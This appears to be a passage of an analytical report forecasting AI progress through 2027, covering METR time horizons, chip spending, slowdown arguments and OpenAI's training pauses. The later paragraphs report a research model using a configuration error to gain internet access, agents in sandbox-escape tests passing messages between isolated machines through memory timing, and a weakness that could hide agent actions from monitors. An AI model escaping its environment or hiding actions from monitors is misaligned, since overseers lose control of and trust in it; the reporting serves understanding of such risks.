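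The group's record shows how quickly such forecasts can change. In August, its most optimistic member gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His model put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times by November at less than 4%. Ryan Greenblatt, who had disputed Ord's account of costs, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to thezvi.

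*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an older forecast from the same group, described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. The group later explained that 2027 was its single most likely year and that its median dates were somewhat later. If METR is right, AI's effect on the pace of research is now five months ahead of the scenario. But as Naam points out, the scenario also had AI completing software tasks several months long by now, and METR's measurements have reached only about a week.

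thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one appeared by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that he expected AI to speed up the company's own development further over the next twelve months, according to therandomarchivist, in *2027*. He has an obvious interest in their believing it.

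### Forecasts of a slowdown

Ord said in 2026 that he expected appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards, and perhaps a little in 2026. He thought developers had enough chips for roughly one more tenfold increase in reinforcement learning after the last one that took little compute. Once those gains ran out, he expected scaling to contribute perhaps half as much to progress as before.

Growth in METR's time horizons has not slowed so far, but this neither confirms nor refutes a forecast about 2027. Ord also expected that the horizons might keep rising because testers put few limits on how much models spend.

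*METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, included a scenario in which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of the year. That slowdown has not appeared, and the latest reported doubling time is about half as long.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes the worry that Claude Mythos Preview improved so much because of an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic couldn't repeat. METR's later findings at Anthropic weaken that explanation but leave other spending as a possible cause. According to Naam, Garicano and Imas find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the speed-up should fade when spending growth slows.

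Naam himself objects to the projection's starting point. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's research work and nine minutes in Google's. Applying the projection's growth factors to OpenAI's 16 minutes gives 40 to 85 minutes at the end of 2027 and 1.25 to 4 hours at the end of 2028. Even if the trend didn't slow, it would reach only 17 hours by the end of 2028.

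This range may still be too high, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's work has grown more slowly than METR's. But a company with routine, well-tested software might get more from the same model, because OpenAI's tasks come from AI research and success varies widely by type of task. Its agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

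### Skills that customers can't use yet

OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models in 2026, although it had the chips to continue. In August it announced a two-week pause and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

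Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days. If they had stopped all progress, they would have set it back by about a fifth of one four-month doubling. They mattered less than any of the main uncertainties in the projection, and they didn't prevent new releases. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, on 17 November, and thezvi's *AI #196* mentions the model's release later that month.

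Safety measures also continue to use compute and restrict training. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring takes extra compute equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. If it monitored all its models this way, the same chips would do about a sixth less useful work. At the projected growth rate for 2027, new chips would make up for that in three months. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages instead, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. That should hamper training on code less than training on tasks that require the live web, because an isolated machine can run and test programs.

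If AI agents get better at security, such interruptions could become more frequent. During the September pause, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and in one test they passed messages between isolated machines through tiny differences in processor memory timing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations haven't checked this.

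Public users also get less security skill than the Zero Energy results suggest, because the public versions of the models have safeguards that block cyberattacks. Public users may not be limited in this way for long. If open-weight models keep trailing the best closed ones by four to seven months, they will reach GPT-6.2 Astra's level on short security tasks between March and June 2027, though they have been further behind on long attacks.

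A deliberate slowdown across the industry would make projections from chip purchases much less useful. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for one with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump oppose it. No binding limit has followed. OpenAI has published the history of its models' perplexity, a measure that rises and falls with pretraining loss, and thezvi reports that OpenAI wants the industry to use this data to set a pace. If other companies published theirs, outsiders could also see whether extra compute was still lowering the loss as expected.

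### What to watch in 2027

The projection could be wrong because companies buy more or fewer chips than expected, or because models improve more or less per chip than expected. The next table lists results that would show which of these happened. The horizons are for the end of 2027 and assume METR can still measure tasks that long.

| Measure | Above the projection | Below the projection |
|---|---|---|
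| Yearly growth in computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold or more | Less than 2-fold |
| METR's 50% horizon | More than 5 weeks | Less than 2.6 weeks |
| 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | More than 85 minutes | Less than 40 minutes |

If horizons exceed the projection while chip sales match it, the cost per success will help explain why. If that cost stays stable relative to what a person would charge, that would suggest better methods, perhaps found with AI's help. If it rises, that would suggest the improvement came from larger test budgets, which would support Ord's argument.

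Weak results could also reduce spending. UBS would reconsider its capex forecasts if larger investments stopped producing matching improvements in AI, or if better algorithms sharply reduced the need for compute, according to Asianet Newsable. Better algorithms could lower capex while models continued to improve quickly.

Models released in the first half of 2027 will mostly use chips bought in 2026 or earlier, when supply was still growing fast. If time horizons stall with these models, a shortage of new chips is unlikely to be the reason. It would be more likely that reinforcement learning had stopped producing gains or that the slowdown was deliberate.
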